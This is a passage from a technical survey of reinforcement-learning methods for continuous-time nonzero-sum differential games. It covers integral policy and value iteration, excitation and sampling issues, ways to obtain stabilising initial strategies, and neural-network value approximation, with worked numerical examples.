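$$p_i\,(1^2 - 0.497^2) = 2.42, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_i \approx \frac{2.42}{0.753} \approx 3.21 .$$

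Someone who knew that a = 5 could check the answer. The controlled state obeys dx/dt = −7x and each player's running cost is 45x², which gives each player a total cost of 45/14 ≈ 3.214 from x = 1.

Both players then reduce their gain from 6 to 3.21. The new gains add up to 6.43, which exceeds 5, so the system stays stable. To check whether they have reached an equilibrium, the players can test the old value 3.21 against data from the new strategies. From x = 1, the state now falls more slowly, to about 0.867 after a tenth of a second. If V = 3.21x² were the value of the new strategies, each player's cost over that interval would be 0.80. The measured cost is 1.68, so the players are far from an equilibrium. Further rounds from this start give estimates of about 6.77, 3.21 and 6.80, an early sign that exact evaluation does not ensure convergence in a game.

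### What each player has to know

Step 4 requires g_i because a player that follows a fixed strategy never observes what a different control would have done in the same state. In the example, the state shrinks at rate 7. The system dx/dt = −x + 0.5u_1 + 0.5u_2 with the same gains of 6 produces the same trajectory and costs, so data from the fixed strategies cannot distinguish the two systems, and both give the estimate p = 3.21. But the improved gains are 3.21 in the original system and 1.61 in the alternative, where each unit of control has half the effect.

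Besides g_i, a player needs only its own cost function and measurements of the full state. The other players' state costs and value functions affect it only through the trajectory, which it observes. If its cost includes the others' control effort, so that some R_ij is nonzero, it must measure their controls or know their strategies to compute that cost.

The players must also agree on when to measure and when to change strategies. In the example, suppose player 2 lowers its gain from 6 to 3 halfway through player 1's measurement. Player 1 then estimates p_1 ≈ 3.81, but the true value is 3.21 against player 2's old strategy and 5.63 against the new one. Players who do not communicate therefore cannot simply run the algorithm side by side, even though none of them needs the others' private data.

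### How many samples, and how varied

A symmetric n×n matrix has n(n + 1)/2 independent entries, so each evaluation needs at least that many intervals. This minimum is 1 for the scalar game, 3 for a two-dimensional state, 10 for four dimensions and 55 for ten. Learners usually collect more intervals than this and use least squares to average out some of the error.

Collecting many samples is not enough if too few of them are linearly independent. The planar game dx/dt = 5x + u_1 + u_2 has a lopsided equilibrium in which player 1 uses gain 9 along some axis and gain 1 perpendicular to it, while player 2 does the reverse. The two gains add up to 10 in every direction, so dx/dt = −5x. Every trajectory therefore runs straight towards the origin, and all the vectors x̄(t_m) − x̄(t_{m+1}) from one trajectory are multiples of a single vector. Even a thousand samples from that trajectory determine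 only one combination of the three unknowns, so the learner needs trajectories from three different directions.

Persistence of excitation is the condition that rules this out. Write φ_m for the vector x̄(t_m) − x̄(t_{m+1}). The data are persistently exciting if there are a window length L and positive constants β_1 and β_2 such that, for every starting index k,

$$\beta_1 I \;\le\; \sum_{m=k}^{k+L}\varphi_m\varphi_m^{T} \;\le\; \beta_2 I .$$

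The lower bound means that every window of data carries information about every unknown. Batch policy iteration needs only a sum that is invertible in each batch. It must meet that requirement again after every change of strategy, because the players cannot reuse old data in this form of the algorithm.

Good control reduces excitation. *Output-feedback online optimal control for a class of nonlinear systems* (2019) notes, for a single controller, that the information along a trajectory vanishes as the state converges. In the scalar example with gains of 6, the state one second after the start is 0.0009, which is indistinguishable from zero with a sensor error of 0.001.

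Wallace and Si (2023), in *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, measured how ill-conditioned the regression can become for a single player. They ran the original integral method on a simulated hypersonic aircraft, with 21 unknowns and 25 samples per evaluation. The regression's condition number, which bounds how much it can magnify relative errors in the data, rose from 4 × 10¹¹ in the first evaluation to 5 × 10¹⁷ in the fifth. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so at that level rounding error alone can make the answer meaningless. The first strategy update made the aircraft unstable whatever settings Wallace and Si tried, and they obtained these figures only by keeping the initial controller in place throughout. Their own algorithm adds probing signals, accounts for them in the regression and reuses the data. It kept the condition number near 7.5 × 10⁶ even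 without its further refinements. Unlike the original method, it requires the designer to know how a nonlinear system's drift differs from its linear part.

The simplest remedy is to restart the system from a new displaced state when the readings become too small. This works because the integral equation relates only the start and end of a single interval, so the intervals need not join up. Resetting the state is easy in a simulation, but on a real machine something has to push the system away from its target, which may be expensive or unsafe. In the aircraft test, Wallace and Si started the original method 1,000 feet per second above cruising speed because it had no other source of excitation.

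Adding probing noise to the controls is easier, but it biases the estimates in the plain algorithm because the data no longer come from the strategies under evaluation. Kamalapurkar and colleagues avoid the need for varied trajectories by checking their equations at preselected points of the state space. This requires the drift, so the method can't be used here unless the players first estimate a model. *Data-Based Reinforcement Learning for Nonzero-Sum Games With Unknown Drift Dynamics* uses experience replay, which stores earlier measurements and reuses them in later updates.

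### Choosing the interval

In theory any T works, but measurement error makes very short intervals a poor choice. Suppose the reading of x(0) in the scalar example is off by 0.001. With T = 0.1, this changes p by about 0.3%. With T = 0.001, it changes p by about 14%, because the state hardly moves between the two readings.

Long intervals leave less of the trajectory for further measurements. With T = 1, the state falls almost to zero within one interval, which gives enough data for one unknown but not for two. The players also keep each strategy longer than they need to before improving it. If the controlled state oscillates, T should not equal half a period, because in a two-dimensional linear system x(t + T) would then be a negative multiple of x(t), and all the regression vectors would again be parallel. Wallace and Si found it best to match the interval to the speed of the motion, with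 6 seconds for the aircraft's slow velocity control and 2 seconds for its faster flight-path control.

A digital player measures the state only at sampling instants, so it must estimate the cost integral with a quadrature rule, a weighted sum of the running costs at those instants. In the scalar example, sampling every 0.1 seconds and using the trapezoidal rule gives p ≈ 3.72 instead of 3.21. Sampling every 0.05 seconds gives 3.34, and every 0.025 seconds gives 3.25, so each halving of the step cuts the error to about a quarter. A longer T does not help, since the relative error in this example depends only on the sampling step.

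*Impact of Computation in Integral Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Time Control* (Cao and Pan, 2024) analysed how such quadrature errors spread through policy iteration for one player and a nonlinear system. In this setting, policy iteration is Newton's method applied to the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, and the quadrature error adds a bounded disturbance to every Newton step. Under the paper's local conditions, the final distance to the optimum is at most a multiple of that disturbance. With N evenly spaced samples, this bound shrinks like 1/N² for the trapezoidal rule, and faster for a more elaborate rule if the cost varies smoothly enough. In a game, simultaneous policy iteration is not Newton's method, so the proof does not carry over directly.

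Yang and colleagues compute the integral by adding a variable for each player whose rate of change is the running cost plus a term that corrects for discounting. They reset this variable to zero at the start of each interval, while the physical state continues undisturbed.

### The two-player method of 2010

In the 2010 method of Vrabie and Lewis for linear systems, each of the two players runs the regression above on its own costs, and both update their gains once both regressions have converged. The method therefore works on three time scales: the continuous motion of the system, the sampling interval, and a slower cycle of strategy updates. In their longer account, Vrabie and Lewis call the extension to N players straightforward. That is true of the algorithm, which is the one set out above, but not necessarily of its convergence.

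The longer account also describes how to find admissible initial strategies without knowing the drift matrix A. Player 2 first does nothing while player 1 learns its optimal control using the single-player method. Player 2 then learns its best response to player 1's strategy. The two resulting strategies together stabilise the system. The procedure still needs an initial stabilising gain for player 1, but it no longer needs an initial joint strategy.

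The order in which the players learn their initial policies matters when a game has several equilibria. In the scalar game with a = 5 and q = 9, player 1 alone would learn a gain of 10.83, and player 2's best response is 0.73. Simultaneous policy iteration moves from there to (9.63, 0.73), then to (9.50, 0.89), and approaches (9, 1), the equilibrium in which player 1's cost is nine times player 2's. If player 2 learns first, the roles reverse. The initialisation therefore determines which player bears most of the cost of stabilising the system.

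Vrabie and Lewis show that each round gives the same matrices as an offline iteration that Li and Gajic published in 1995, which solves one linear matrix equation per player and requires knowing A. The online version therefore has the same convergence properties as the offline one. They also show that it is only a quasi-Newton method, because player 1's update accounts for how player 1's equation changes with P_1 but ignores the simultaneous change in P_2.

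The test was a simulation with four state variables and one control per player. Each player's cost also included the other's control effort. The only excitation was an initial displacement in one variable. Each player estimated 10 unknowns from 15 samples taken 0.2 seconds apart, so the strategies changed every 3 seconds. After 7 rounds, both value matrices matched the solution that an offline method had found from the full model. The simulation had no noise, which made it easier to estimate the unknowns from a decaying state.

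### Games with random noise and jumps

The integral argument also works for random systems if the players replace costs and values with their averages. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Nash Equilibrium Learning for Nonzero-Sum Jump-Diffusion Games*, study linear N-player games disturbed by Brownian motion, which is continuous, and by a Poisson process, which produces sudden jumps at random times, like those caused by equipment failures or insurance claims. The size of both disturbances can depend on the state and on every player's control.

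For fixed linear strategies that stabilise the system, the value is still quadratic, and

$$x(t)^{T}P_i\,x(t) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\int_t^{t+T} r_i\,d\tau + x(t+T)^{T}P_i\,x(t+T)\Bigr],$$

where 𝔼 is the expected value given what has happened up to time t. Wang and colleagues prove that a matrix P_i satisfies this equation for all starting states and all sufficiently short intervals exactly when it solves the matrix equation for the noisy system. Evaluation therefore needs neither the drift nor the coefficients of the noise. A single random trajectory gives only one draw of the quantity inside the brackets, however, so in practice the players have to average over many.

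Improvement becomes much more demanding. Consider two players with dx = (ax + u_1 + u_2)dt + (d_1u_1 + d_2u_2)dW, where W is the Brownian motion and r is the price of player 1's own effort. Minimising player 1's expected cost gives

$$(r + d_1^2 p_1)\,u_1 + d_1d_2\,p_1\,u_2 = -p_1x .$$

Player 1's control now adds noise as well as pushing the state, which raises its effective weight in the cost function from r to r + d_1²p_1. The players are also coupled directly, because the noise from player 1's control depends on how hard player 2 is acting at the same moment. They can't improve their strategies separately, as they could in the noise-free game. They have to solve one joint system of equations for all the new gains, which requires every player's value matrix and every coefficient of the dynamics except the drift matrix A. "Partially known dynamics" therefore assumes much more knowledge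 here than in the deterministic game.

Wang and colleagues simulated a two-player game with a two-dimensional state. They could start from zero gains because the system was stable without control. The algorithm stopped after 15 updates, and every set of strategies along the way kept the system stable, even though the starting point failed the test that their local convergence guarantee depends on.

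## Value iteration without a stabilising start

Policy iteration has to start from strategies that together stabilise the system, but players who do not know the drift have little information for choosing them.

### Why the first strategy is hard to find

In the scalar game dx/dt = ax + u_1 + u_2, any gains that add up to more than a will stabilise the system, so players who know an upper limit on a can choose large gains. With two state variables, this can fail. For example, if dx_1/dt = a x_2 and dx_2/dt = u, with u = −k_1x_1 − k_2x_2, the state returns to the origin only if k_2 > 0 and ak_1 > 0. Every pair of gains that works for a = 1 therefore makes the state grow when a = −1, so a player who does not know the sign of a cannot choose gains that are sure to stabilise the system.

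Testing gains on a real machine can damage it. Wu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Policy Iteration Without an Initial Stabilizing Policy* that, for a single controller, finding a stabilising gain and confirming that it is one may require the model that the learning method was meant to make unnecessary. In a game, the players must also jointly find a stabilising set of strategies or, with the sequential procedure of Vrabie and Lewis, at least one stabilising gain for player 1.

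### Small steps along the Riccati residual

For one controller on a linear system, define the Riccati residual of a symmetric matrix P as

$$\mathcal{R}(P) = A^{T}P + PA - PBR^{-1}B^{T}P + Q .$$

𝓡(P) is zero exactly when P solves the Riccati equation. Value iteration in continuous time follows dP/ds = 𝓡(P), and its solution P(s) gives the lowest possible cost, xᵀP(s)x, over a horizon of length s with terminal cost xᵀP(0)x. Even an unstable system has a finite cost over a finite horizon, so the computation can start from any positive semidefinite matrix, including zero.

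Bian and Jiang published an algorithm in 2016 that follows this path in discrete steps. Bian and Jiang (2018), in *Continuous-Time Robust Dynamic Programming*, restate it as

$$P_{k+1} = P_k + h_k\,\mathcal{R}(P_k),$$

where the step sizes h_k shrink to zero but add up to infinity. Steps that are too large can overshoot badly. In the one-player example dx/dt = x + u with running cost x² + u², the residual is 1 + 2p − p². A step of 0.5 from p = 10 leads to −29.5, and another leads to about −494. The algorithm guards against this with a bound on the size of P. If an estimate exceeds the bound or is no longer positive, the computation restarts from P_0 with a larger bound and the smaller steps it has reached by then. Gießler, Thömmes and Hohmann (2026), in *Data-Driven Continuous-Time LQR*, state the convergence theorem with one more condition, that the squares of the step sizes have a finite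 sum. The sequence then converges to the optimal P from every positive semidefinite start.

In the example, value iteration from p = 0 with step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on gives p = 1, 2, 2.33, 2.39 and 2.40, while the optimum is 2.414. Progress then slows because the sum of the first k step sizes grows only like the logarithm of k. The error falls roughly like k^(−2.8), so each further correct digit more than doubles the total number of iterations needed. Policy iteration roughly doubles the number of correct digits in every round once it is close to the optimum.

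The residual contains A, but a learner can get the term AᵀP + PA from data. Along any trajectory, whatever the control,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\bigl(x^{T}Px\bigr) = x^{T}(A^{T}P+PA)x + 2u^{T}B^{T}Px ,$$

and integrating over many intervals gives a linear regression. The regressors depend on the recorded states and controls and not on P, so one batch of data serves for every step, and no intermediate strategy needs to run on the machine. The machine still has to survive the recording. Without control, the scalar system with a = 5 grows about 150-fold in one second.

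Bian and Jiang tested an online version on a simulated body with a position, a velocity and an actuator force. This version also estimates BᵀP, so it does not need B. The sensors were noisy. The controller started from zero plus probing noise, which is not admissible because a displaced body would stay displaced. The learned value matrix was close to the exact one for squared position (7.46 against 7.40) but less accurate for squared velocity (0.51 against 0.38).

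In a game, each player takes steps along its own residual, the right-hand side of its coupled Riccati equation. Bian and Jiang prove convergence for two players that start close enough to an equilibrium and affect each other weakly enough. If every B_i has full rank, a designer can obtain convergence under stronger coupling by making the state costs Q_i large relative to the control costs R_i. Players whose costs are given cannot do this, because changing the costs changes the game. Convergence can fail when the coupling is too strong. In the scalar game with a = 5 and q = 9, any slight asymmetry between the players drives the computation away from the shared equilibrium. The method for games also needs the model.

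Their example is a portfolio of 20 stocks and a bond. Each stock is a player, and the common state is the investor's wealth relative to a target. They estimated the growth rates online and chose cost weights small enough to satisfy the coupling condition. After 1,000 iterations all value estimates had converged, and the portfolio earned more than an equally weighted one with about the same volatility.

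### The integral form for two players

Yang and colleagues replace the residual by measured costs. Each of the two players discounts future costs by the factor e^(−2α_iτ), where α_i is its discount rate, and chooses a learning rate η_i between 0 and 1. From the current matrix P_i, it computes a new one from

$$x_t^{T}P_i^{\text{new}}x_t = (1-\eta_i)\,x_t^{T}P_ix_t + \eta_i\Bigl[\int_t^{t+T}\! e^{-2\alpha_i(\tau-t)}r_i\,d\tau + e^{-2\alpha_iT}x_{t+T}^{T}P_i\,x_{t+T}\Bigr].$$

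As in policy iteration, both players keep their strategies fixed while they collect samples and fit the new matrices by least squares, and then switch to the improved gains K_i at the same time.

In policy iteration, the unknown new value appears at both ends of the interval. Value iteration uses the old estimate at the far end, so the player can compute the right-hand side from measurements, and the regression has a solution whether or not the strategies stabilise the system. In the one-player example, with no discount, T = 0.5 and η = 1, the estimates starting from p = 0 are 0.86, 1.92, 2.30, 2.39 and 2.41. The first two strategies, with gains of 0 and 0.86, let the state grow, yet the sequence approaches the optimum. Policy iteration started from a gain of 0.5 went to the wrong root.

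Yang and colleagues show that the update equals

$$P_i^{\text{new}} = P_i + \eta_i\int_0^{T} e^{\bar A_i^{T}t}\,\mathcal{R}_i(P_1,P_2)\,e^{\bar A_i t}\,dt, \qquad \bar A_i = A - B_1K_1 - B_2K_2 - \alpha_iI ,$$

where 𝓡_i is player i's residual with the discount included. For a short interval this is Bian and Jiang's step with size η_iT. For a long interval, η_i = 1 and a stable Ā_i (all eigenvalues with negative real parts), it is a full policy evaluation. The choice of T thus places the method between value iteration and policy iteration.

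### What the theorems guarantee

If the initial matrices are positive definite, all later ones are too, because the update adds positive terms. This needs no stability.

The other guarantees require a start for which both matrices Ā_i are stable. The closed-loop system may then still be unstable, if the state grows more slowly than the rate α_i. With α_i = 0 this is the old requirement of a stabilising start, so the theory relaxes that requirement only as far as the players discount the future. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the undiscounted one-player example shows.

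To keep Ā_i stable from one round to the next, the larger learning rate must satisfy

$$\eta_{\max} < \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\bigl(\|H_1Y_i\|^2+\|H_2Y_i\|^2\bigr)\bigl(\|M_1\|^2+\|M_2\|^2\bigr)}}$$

for both players. Here H_j = B_jR_jj⁻¹B_jᵀ, M_i is the integral in the update formula, and Y_i solves Ā_iᵀY_i + Y_iĀ_i = −I. The limit changes in every round, and both M_i and Y_i depend on the unknown drift. A learner can recover M_i from the change in its estimate, but only after making the update. Y_i is the discounted value matrix for the running cost |x|², so one extra regression could estimate it. The algorithm includes no such check. Even when the condition holds, it ensures only that the state does not grow faster than the discount rates allow.

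The convergence theorem bounds the size of player 1's residual after an update:

$$\|\mathcal{R}_1^{\text{new}}\| \le \|\mathcal{R}_1\| - \eta_1\rho_1 + \eta_1^2\sigma_1 + \|\beta_1\| .$$

The ρ_1 term is the progress from player 1's own update, the σ_1 term is the overshoot, and the β_1 term comes from player 2's simultaneous update. The residual cannot grow if the progress outweighs the other two terms, which requires η_1 to lie between two limits. If player 2 affects player 1 too strongly, no learning rate meets this condition, so the condition is a weak-coupling requirement in another form. The limits again depend on the current iterate and the drift, and player 1's limits also depend on η_2.

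Yang and colleagues then conclude that the matrices converge to the Nash solution. This does not follow from their inequality, because a residual that never grows can level off above zero. A proof would need to show that the residual shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round, or something equivalent.

Their theorem on the discount is false as stated. Heavy discounting can make an unstable system optimal, because a player that gives little weight to the future has little reason to spend control effort on stability now. The theorem says that the system at the Nash equilibrium is stable if α_1 is at most the norm of (H_1Q_1)^(1/2), or if the corresponding condition holds for player 2. Take A = diag(1, 0), B_1 equal to the identity, Q_1 = diag(1, 100), R_11 = 1 and α_1 = 5, with a second player whose control has no effect. The norm is 10, so the condition holds. For the first state variable,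 the Riccati equation is p² + 8p − 1 = 0, which gives p = 0.12. The closed-loop rate is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, so the state grows. The condition fails to rule out this instability because the norm is set by the most heavily penalised direction, and the unstable direction is lightly penalised. In this example the first variable is stable only if the discount rate is below 1.

### The four-state experiment

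Yang and colleagues simulated a linear system with four state variables and one control per player, using discount rates of 5 and 10 and an interval of T = 0.5 seconds. Each player has 10 unknowns and uses 15 samples per update, so the strategies change every 7.5 seconds. Starting from identity matrices, with learning rates of 0.7 and then 1.0, the estimates converged within 5 updates to the values that model-based policy iteration had found. The higher rate was faster, and Yang and colleagues report that it was also faster than policy iteration.

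The discount accounts for much of this speed. The old estimate at the far end of the interval is multiplied by e^(−2α_iT), which is e^(−5) for player 1 and e^(−10) for player 2. With η = 1, each update is therefore almost a complete policy evaluation, and any advantage over policy iteration from the same start should be small. With η = 0.7, the update keeps 30% of the old estimate, so five updates leave roughly 0.2% of the initial error. The estimate then looks converged on a plot but is still far from the stopping threshold of 10⁻⁸.

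The discount also changes the game. Player 1 gives a cost one second away e^(−10) times the weight of a cost now. If the state hardly moves in a tenth of a second, player 1's value matrix is close to Q_1/10. The first and last diagonal entries of the equilibrium matrix are 0.346 and 0.511, compared with 0.35 and 0.50 in Q_1/10. The experiment solves a game between very short-sighted players, and its speed is weak evidence of how fast the method would solve a game with slight discounting or none.

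The test does not examine the claim about the start either. The system is unstable without control, but the gains computed from identity matrices already stabilise it, so the run began from an admissible pair. A start that satisfied only the weaker condition could have been dangerous, because with α_1 = 5 and α_2 = 10 the condition allows a state to grow at a rate of 4 per second, which would multiply it by about 10¹³ in the 7.5 seconds between updates. The final gains do stabilise this system, though its slowest motion decays at only about 0.2 per second.

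### One leader and several followers

In all the games so far, the players choose at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, a leader chooses first and the followers respond. *Multiplayer Stackelberg-Nash Game for Nonlinear System via Value Iteration-Based Integral Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats a nonlinear system with one leader and several followers. The followers play a Nash game among themselves given the leader's strategy, and the leader chooses the strategy that is best for itself, knowing how they will react.

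A small example shows what leading changes. Let the state be one-dimensional, with leader control u_0, follower control u_1 and input dynamics g_0 and g_1. Suppose that the follower's running cost contains u_1² + 2θu_0u_1, so that its effort is cheaper or dearer depending on what the leader does. Minimising the follower's Hamiltonian gives

$$u_1 = -\theta u_0 - \tfrac12 g_1V_1' .$$

If the leader pays u_0² for its own control and nothing for the follower's, inserting this reaction into the leader's Hamiltonian and minimising gives

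$$u_0 = -\tfrac12\,(g_0-\theta g_1)\,V_0' .$$

In a Nash game the leader would take u_1 as fixed and use g_0 in place of g_0 − θg_1. Without the cross term the two formulas agree, so moving first helps only if the leader's control changes the follower's best response at that moment. The leader must also know the follower's input dynamics and θ, which is more than a player in a Nash game needs to know.

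The lower level first finds the followers' best reactions, and the upper level then uses them to find the leader's strategy. The learning algorithm is a two-level form of integral value iteration that requires knowledge of only part of the dynamics. It represents the value functions with neural networks and fits their weights by least squares. The strategies converge asymptotically to the Stackelberg-Nash equilibrium if the players are weakly coupled, as in Bian and Jiang's result for linear games.

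A real run has to stop after finitely many rounds, and value iteration may at that point hold strategies that do not stabilise the system. The method therefore has termination tests that guarantee an admissible set of strategies. The update equation itself suggests how a test of this kind can work. If V_new(x) equals the cost over the next interval plus V_old at its end, then

$$V_{\text{old}}(x(t+T)) - V_{\text{old}}(x(t)) = \bigl[V_{\text{new}}-V_{\text{old}}\bigr](x(t)) - \int_t^{t+T} r\,d\tau .$$

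If the latest change in the estimate is smaller than the cost over the interval at every state away from the origin, the previous estimate, V_old, decreases along every trajectory. If V_old is also positive away from the origin, the strategies drive the state to the origin. This test requires only one player's value function. Two simulations illustrate the algorithm's effectiveness, but they cannot establish how weak the coupling must be in general.

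### Nonlinear value iteration and the zero-sum case

Bertsekas notes that continuous-time value iteration for nonlinear systems raises difficult questions of stability and of convergence to a steady solution. *Convergence Analysis of Value Iteration Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems* (Xiao and Zhang, 2024) addresses convergence in this setting. *Online Reinforcement Learning for a Class of Partially Unknown Continuous-time Nonlinear Systems* (Su, 2017) presents an integral version that learns online when part of the dynamics is unknown. It needs only one neural network, for the value function, because the strategy follows from that function's gradient.

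Fu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Online Iterative Adaptive Dynamic Programming Approach for Solving the Zero-Sum Game*, extend Su's result to a controller u playing against a disturbance w. The drift is unknown and both input dynamics are known. The running cost U is xᵀQx + uᵀR_1u − wᵀR_2w. Starting from V_0 = 0, the method repeats

$$V_{i+1}(x(t)) = \int_t^{t+T}U\,d\tau + V_i(x(t+T)),$$

and obtains both strategies from the gradient of V_i. The convergence proof assumes a constant θ such that the value V* left at the end of an interval is at most θ times the cost paid during it. With V_0 = 0, the estimates then satisfy

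$$\Bigl[1-\Bigl(\frac{\theta}{1+\theta}\Bigr)^{i}\Bigr]V^* \;\le\; V_i \;\le\; V^* .$$

If θ = 4, for instance, the guaranteed error falls by a fifth in each round. Short intervals make θ large and convergence slow.

The proof of this bound does not cover the algorithm, for two reasons. First, it requires the assumption to hold for every disturbance the opponent might choose, but a strong, rapidly alternating disturbance makes the cost over an interval negative while V* stays nonnegative, so no θ satisfies the inequality. Second, it takes each V_{i+1} to be the exact minimax value over the interval, whereas the algorithm uses the strategies that are best at each instant against V_i. The two methods agree only as T shrinks to zero.

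Fu and colleagues learn the gradient of the value function directly instead of differentiating an approximate value function. Updating the gradient requires knowing how the state at the end of an interval depends on the state at the start, so they train a second neural network to model the drift. The implementation therefore identifies the system, although the underlying value update does not require this. They tested the method on a simulated system with two state variables. Near the origin, the drift pushes the state away at a rate of about 3.9, so the initial strategy of no control was not admissible. The weights of the gradient network settled during the 15-second run.

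### Other ways to obtain a first strategy

Several methods keep policy iteration and change how it begins. Most of the results concern a single controller on a linear system.

*Bias.* *Bias-policy iteration based adaptive dynamic programming for unknown continuous-time linear systems* changes the evaluation equation, so that a shifted matrix has to be stable instead of the closed-loop matrix. The idea is easy to see in the one-player example. Adding a term that penalises changes from the old estimate p gives

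$$2(1-k)\,p' + 1 + k^2 = 2b\,(p'-p),$$

where k = p is the current gain and b is the bias. The equation has a meaningful solution whenever b > 1 − k. With b = 3 and p = 0, it gives 0.25, 0.57 and 0.92 and goes on towards 2.414. Once p′ = p the extra term vanishes, so the answer is that of the original problem, which a discount would have changed. A small bias makes the method behave like policy iteration and a large one like value iteration. The learner has to choose a large enough bias without knowing the drift.

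Homotopy methods start from an artificial system that is stable without control, typically one with drift matrix A − sI for a large s. They lower s to zero in stages, starting each stage with the strategy from the previous one. Evaluating a strategy on the shifted system is equivalent to evaluating it on the real system with discount rate s, so data from the real system are enough.

Handwerker, Thömmes and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise*, use a homotopy to find stabilising starting strategies for games with any number of players. They note that earlier homotopy methods for games require each player to be able to stabilise the system alone. Because the starting strategies need not form an equilibrium, their method treats all the players as one controller while finding them. If any joint linear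 strategy stabilises the system, the method finds one in finitely many steps, though it needs the full model. In the scalar game with a = 5 and q = 9, a shift of s = 6 changes the drift coefficient to −1. The gains that minimise the players' joint cost on this shifted system are 2.54 each. They add up to 5.08, which is enough to stabilise the original game after a single stage. The players must cooperate to find these gains, even if they compete afterwards.

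Yang, Wu and Wáng (2026) combine a homotopy with learning for multiplayer games in which the players know none of the dynamics. After the first stage produces stabilising strategies, the players improve them one after another. In two simulations, the system tracks a sinusoidal reference.

Hybrid iteration runs value iteration until a test on the data shows that the current gain stabilises the system, and then switches to policy iteration. The usual test is whether xᵀPx, with the current estimate P, decreases along every closed-loop trajectory. A gain can stabilise the system long before it passes this test, because P may be a poor measure of stability while it is still far from the solution.

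*Finite-horizon bootstrap.* Wu and Zhu evaluate strategies over a finite horizon, where every bounded strategy has a finite cost. Policy iteration then converges from any bounded initial strategy, including no control. The resulting gain varies with time, and the method uses its value at time zero as a constant gain. The calculation uses the slightly more unstable drift A + ρI to provide a safety margin. As the horizon grows, the constant gain approaches one that stabilises even this shifted system. The algorithm tests each candidate gain on recorded data and lengthens the horizon until one passes. A gain passes if some quadratic function falls along the trajectories, so with exact data the test accepts exactly the gains that meet the required stability margin.

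The method was tested on a simulated chemical reactor that has four state variables and two controls and is unstable without control. The first five horizons, from 0.1 to 0.24 seconds, produced gains that failed, but the sixth, 0.31 seconds, succeeded. The regression was also demanding, with 144 unknowns, compared with 18 for the stability test alone.

Wu and Zhu also compared the bootstrap with a homotopy method and a hybrid method on two masses joined by springs. The last column gives the slowest decay rate under the gain each method found.

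| Method | Iterations until a certified gain | Slowest decay rate |
|---|---|---|
| Homotopy | 101 | 1.48 |
| Hybrid iteration | 193 | 0.34 |
| Finite-horizon bootstrap | 3 | 0.01 |

These iteration counts exaggerate the bootstrap's lead. The springs have no damping, so without control the masses oscillate forever, but the oscillations don't grow, and a tiny gain is enough to stabilise the system. The bootstrap stopped at such a gain. The hybrid method's gains had stabilised the system well before iteration 193, but its stricter test did not confirm this until then. Each bootstrap iteration also solves a much larger regression.

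The bootstrap is a method for one controller. Players in a game could use it as Handwerker and colleagues use their homotopy, by acting as one controller until they have a joint strategy that stabilises the system. The stability test does not depend on the players' costs, so it would not need to change, but the players would have to share records of all their controls.

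## Approximating the value functions with neural networks

The value functions of a nonlinear game generally cannot be described exactly with finitely many parameters, so each player must choose a finite set of basis functions to approximate its own. That choice limits how close learning can come to an equilibrium.

### Weights and basis functions

Player i picks K functions of the state, collected in a vector φ_i(x), and writes

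$$V_i(x) = W_i^{T}\varphi_i(x) + \varepsilon_i(x).$$

The basis functions φ_i are fixed and may be monomials, such as x_1x_2, or sigmoids. The weights W_i are K unknown constants, and ε_i is the approximation error. Control engineers call this a neural network with one hidden layer. Because only the output weights adapt, the approximation is linear in the unknowns, so evaluating a fixed strategy is still a linear regression.

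A player also needs the gradient of V_i, which sets its control. Vamvoudakis (2011), in *Online Learning Algorithms for Differential Dynamic Games and Optimal Control*, relies on a higher-order version of the Weierstrass approximation theorem. If V_i is smooth, some bases make the errors in both V_i and its gradient shrink to zero uniformly over a bounded region as K grows. The theorem gives no guarantee outside that region, and V_i may not be smooth. For example, in the bilinear game with V_i = (2/√3)|x|, which has a kink at the origin, every polynomial has a gradient error of at least 1.15 near that point.

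### The Bellman residual

Suppose that player i currently holds the weight estimate Ŵ_i. Inserting it into the differential Bellman equation leaves an error, the Bellman residual:

$$e_i = r_i + \hat W_i^{T}\sigma_i, \qquad \sigma_i = \nabla\varphi_i(x)\Bigl(f(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j(x)u_j\Bigr).$$

The vector σ_i contains the rates at which the basis functions change as the state moves. Even the ideal weights leave a residual of −∇ε_iᵀ(f + Σ_j g_ju_j), so the residual cannot be zero everywhere if the basis is imperfect.

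Least squares collects M samples and solves for all the weights at once:

$$\hat W_i = -\Bigl(\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_{i,m}\sigma_{i,m}^{T}\Bigr)^{-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_{i,m}\,r_{i,m}.$$

The alternative is to adjust the weights continuously, in the direction that reduces the squared residual at the current state:

$$\frac{d\hat W_i}{dt} = -a\,\frac{\sigma_i}{(1+\sigma_i^{T}\sigma_i)^2}\,\bigl(\sigma_i^{T}\hat W_i + r_i\bigr).$$

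The constant a is the learning gain, and the denominator keeps the update bounded when σ_i is large.

Gradient updates can be slow. For the scalar game dx/dt = 5x + u_1 + u_2 with costs 9x² + u_i², gains of 6 for both players, and the single basis function x², we have σ = −14x² and r = 45x², and the residual vanishes at the true weight of about 3.21. The weight error shrinks at the rate aσ²/(1 + σ²)². The denominator makes this rate small at x = 1, and σ is almost zero near the origin. With a = 1, a complete run from x = 1 to rest removes only about 3.5% of the error, so it takes about 130 such runs to reduce the error to 1% of its initial size. Raising a to 10 reduces this to 13 runs. Online methods therefore add probing noise to keep the state moving.

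### A critic and an actor for each player

Policy iteration evaluates a strategy completely before improving it. *Multi-player non-zero-sum games* removes the alternation. Each player has two networks, and all 2N networks adapt at the same time while the system runs. The critic, with weights Ŵ_i, estimates the player's value. The actor, with weights Ŵ_{a,i}, sets its control:

$$\hat u_i = -\tfrac12 R_{ii}^{-1}g_i(x)^{T}\nabla\varphi_i(x)^{T}\hat W_{a,i}.$$

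Both networks use the same basis and estimate the same ideal weights W_i. Kamalapurkar and colleagues keep separate estimates because the stability proof uses them and because they make the residual linear in the critic's weights. With a single estimate, the player's control would also contain those weights, and the residual would be quadratic in them.

Each critic follows the gradient law above, with the actors' controls inserted into r_i and σ_i. Since σ_i contains f and every g_j, the players must know the full dynamics.

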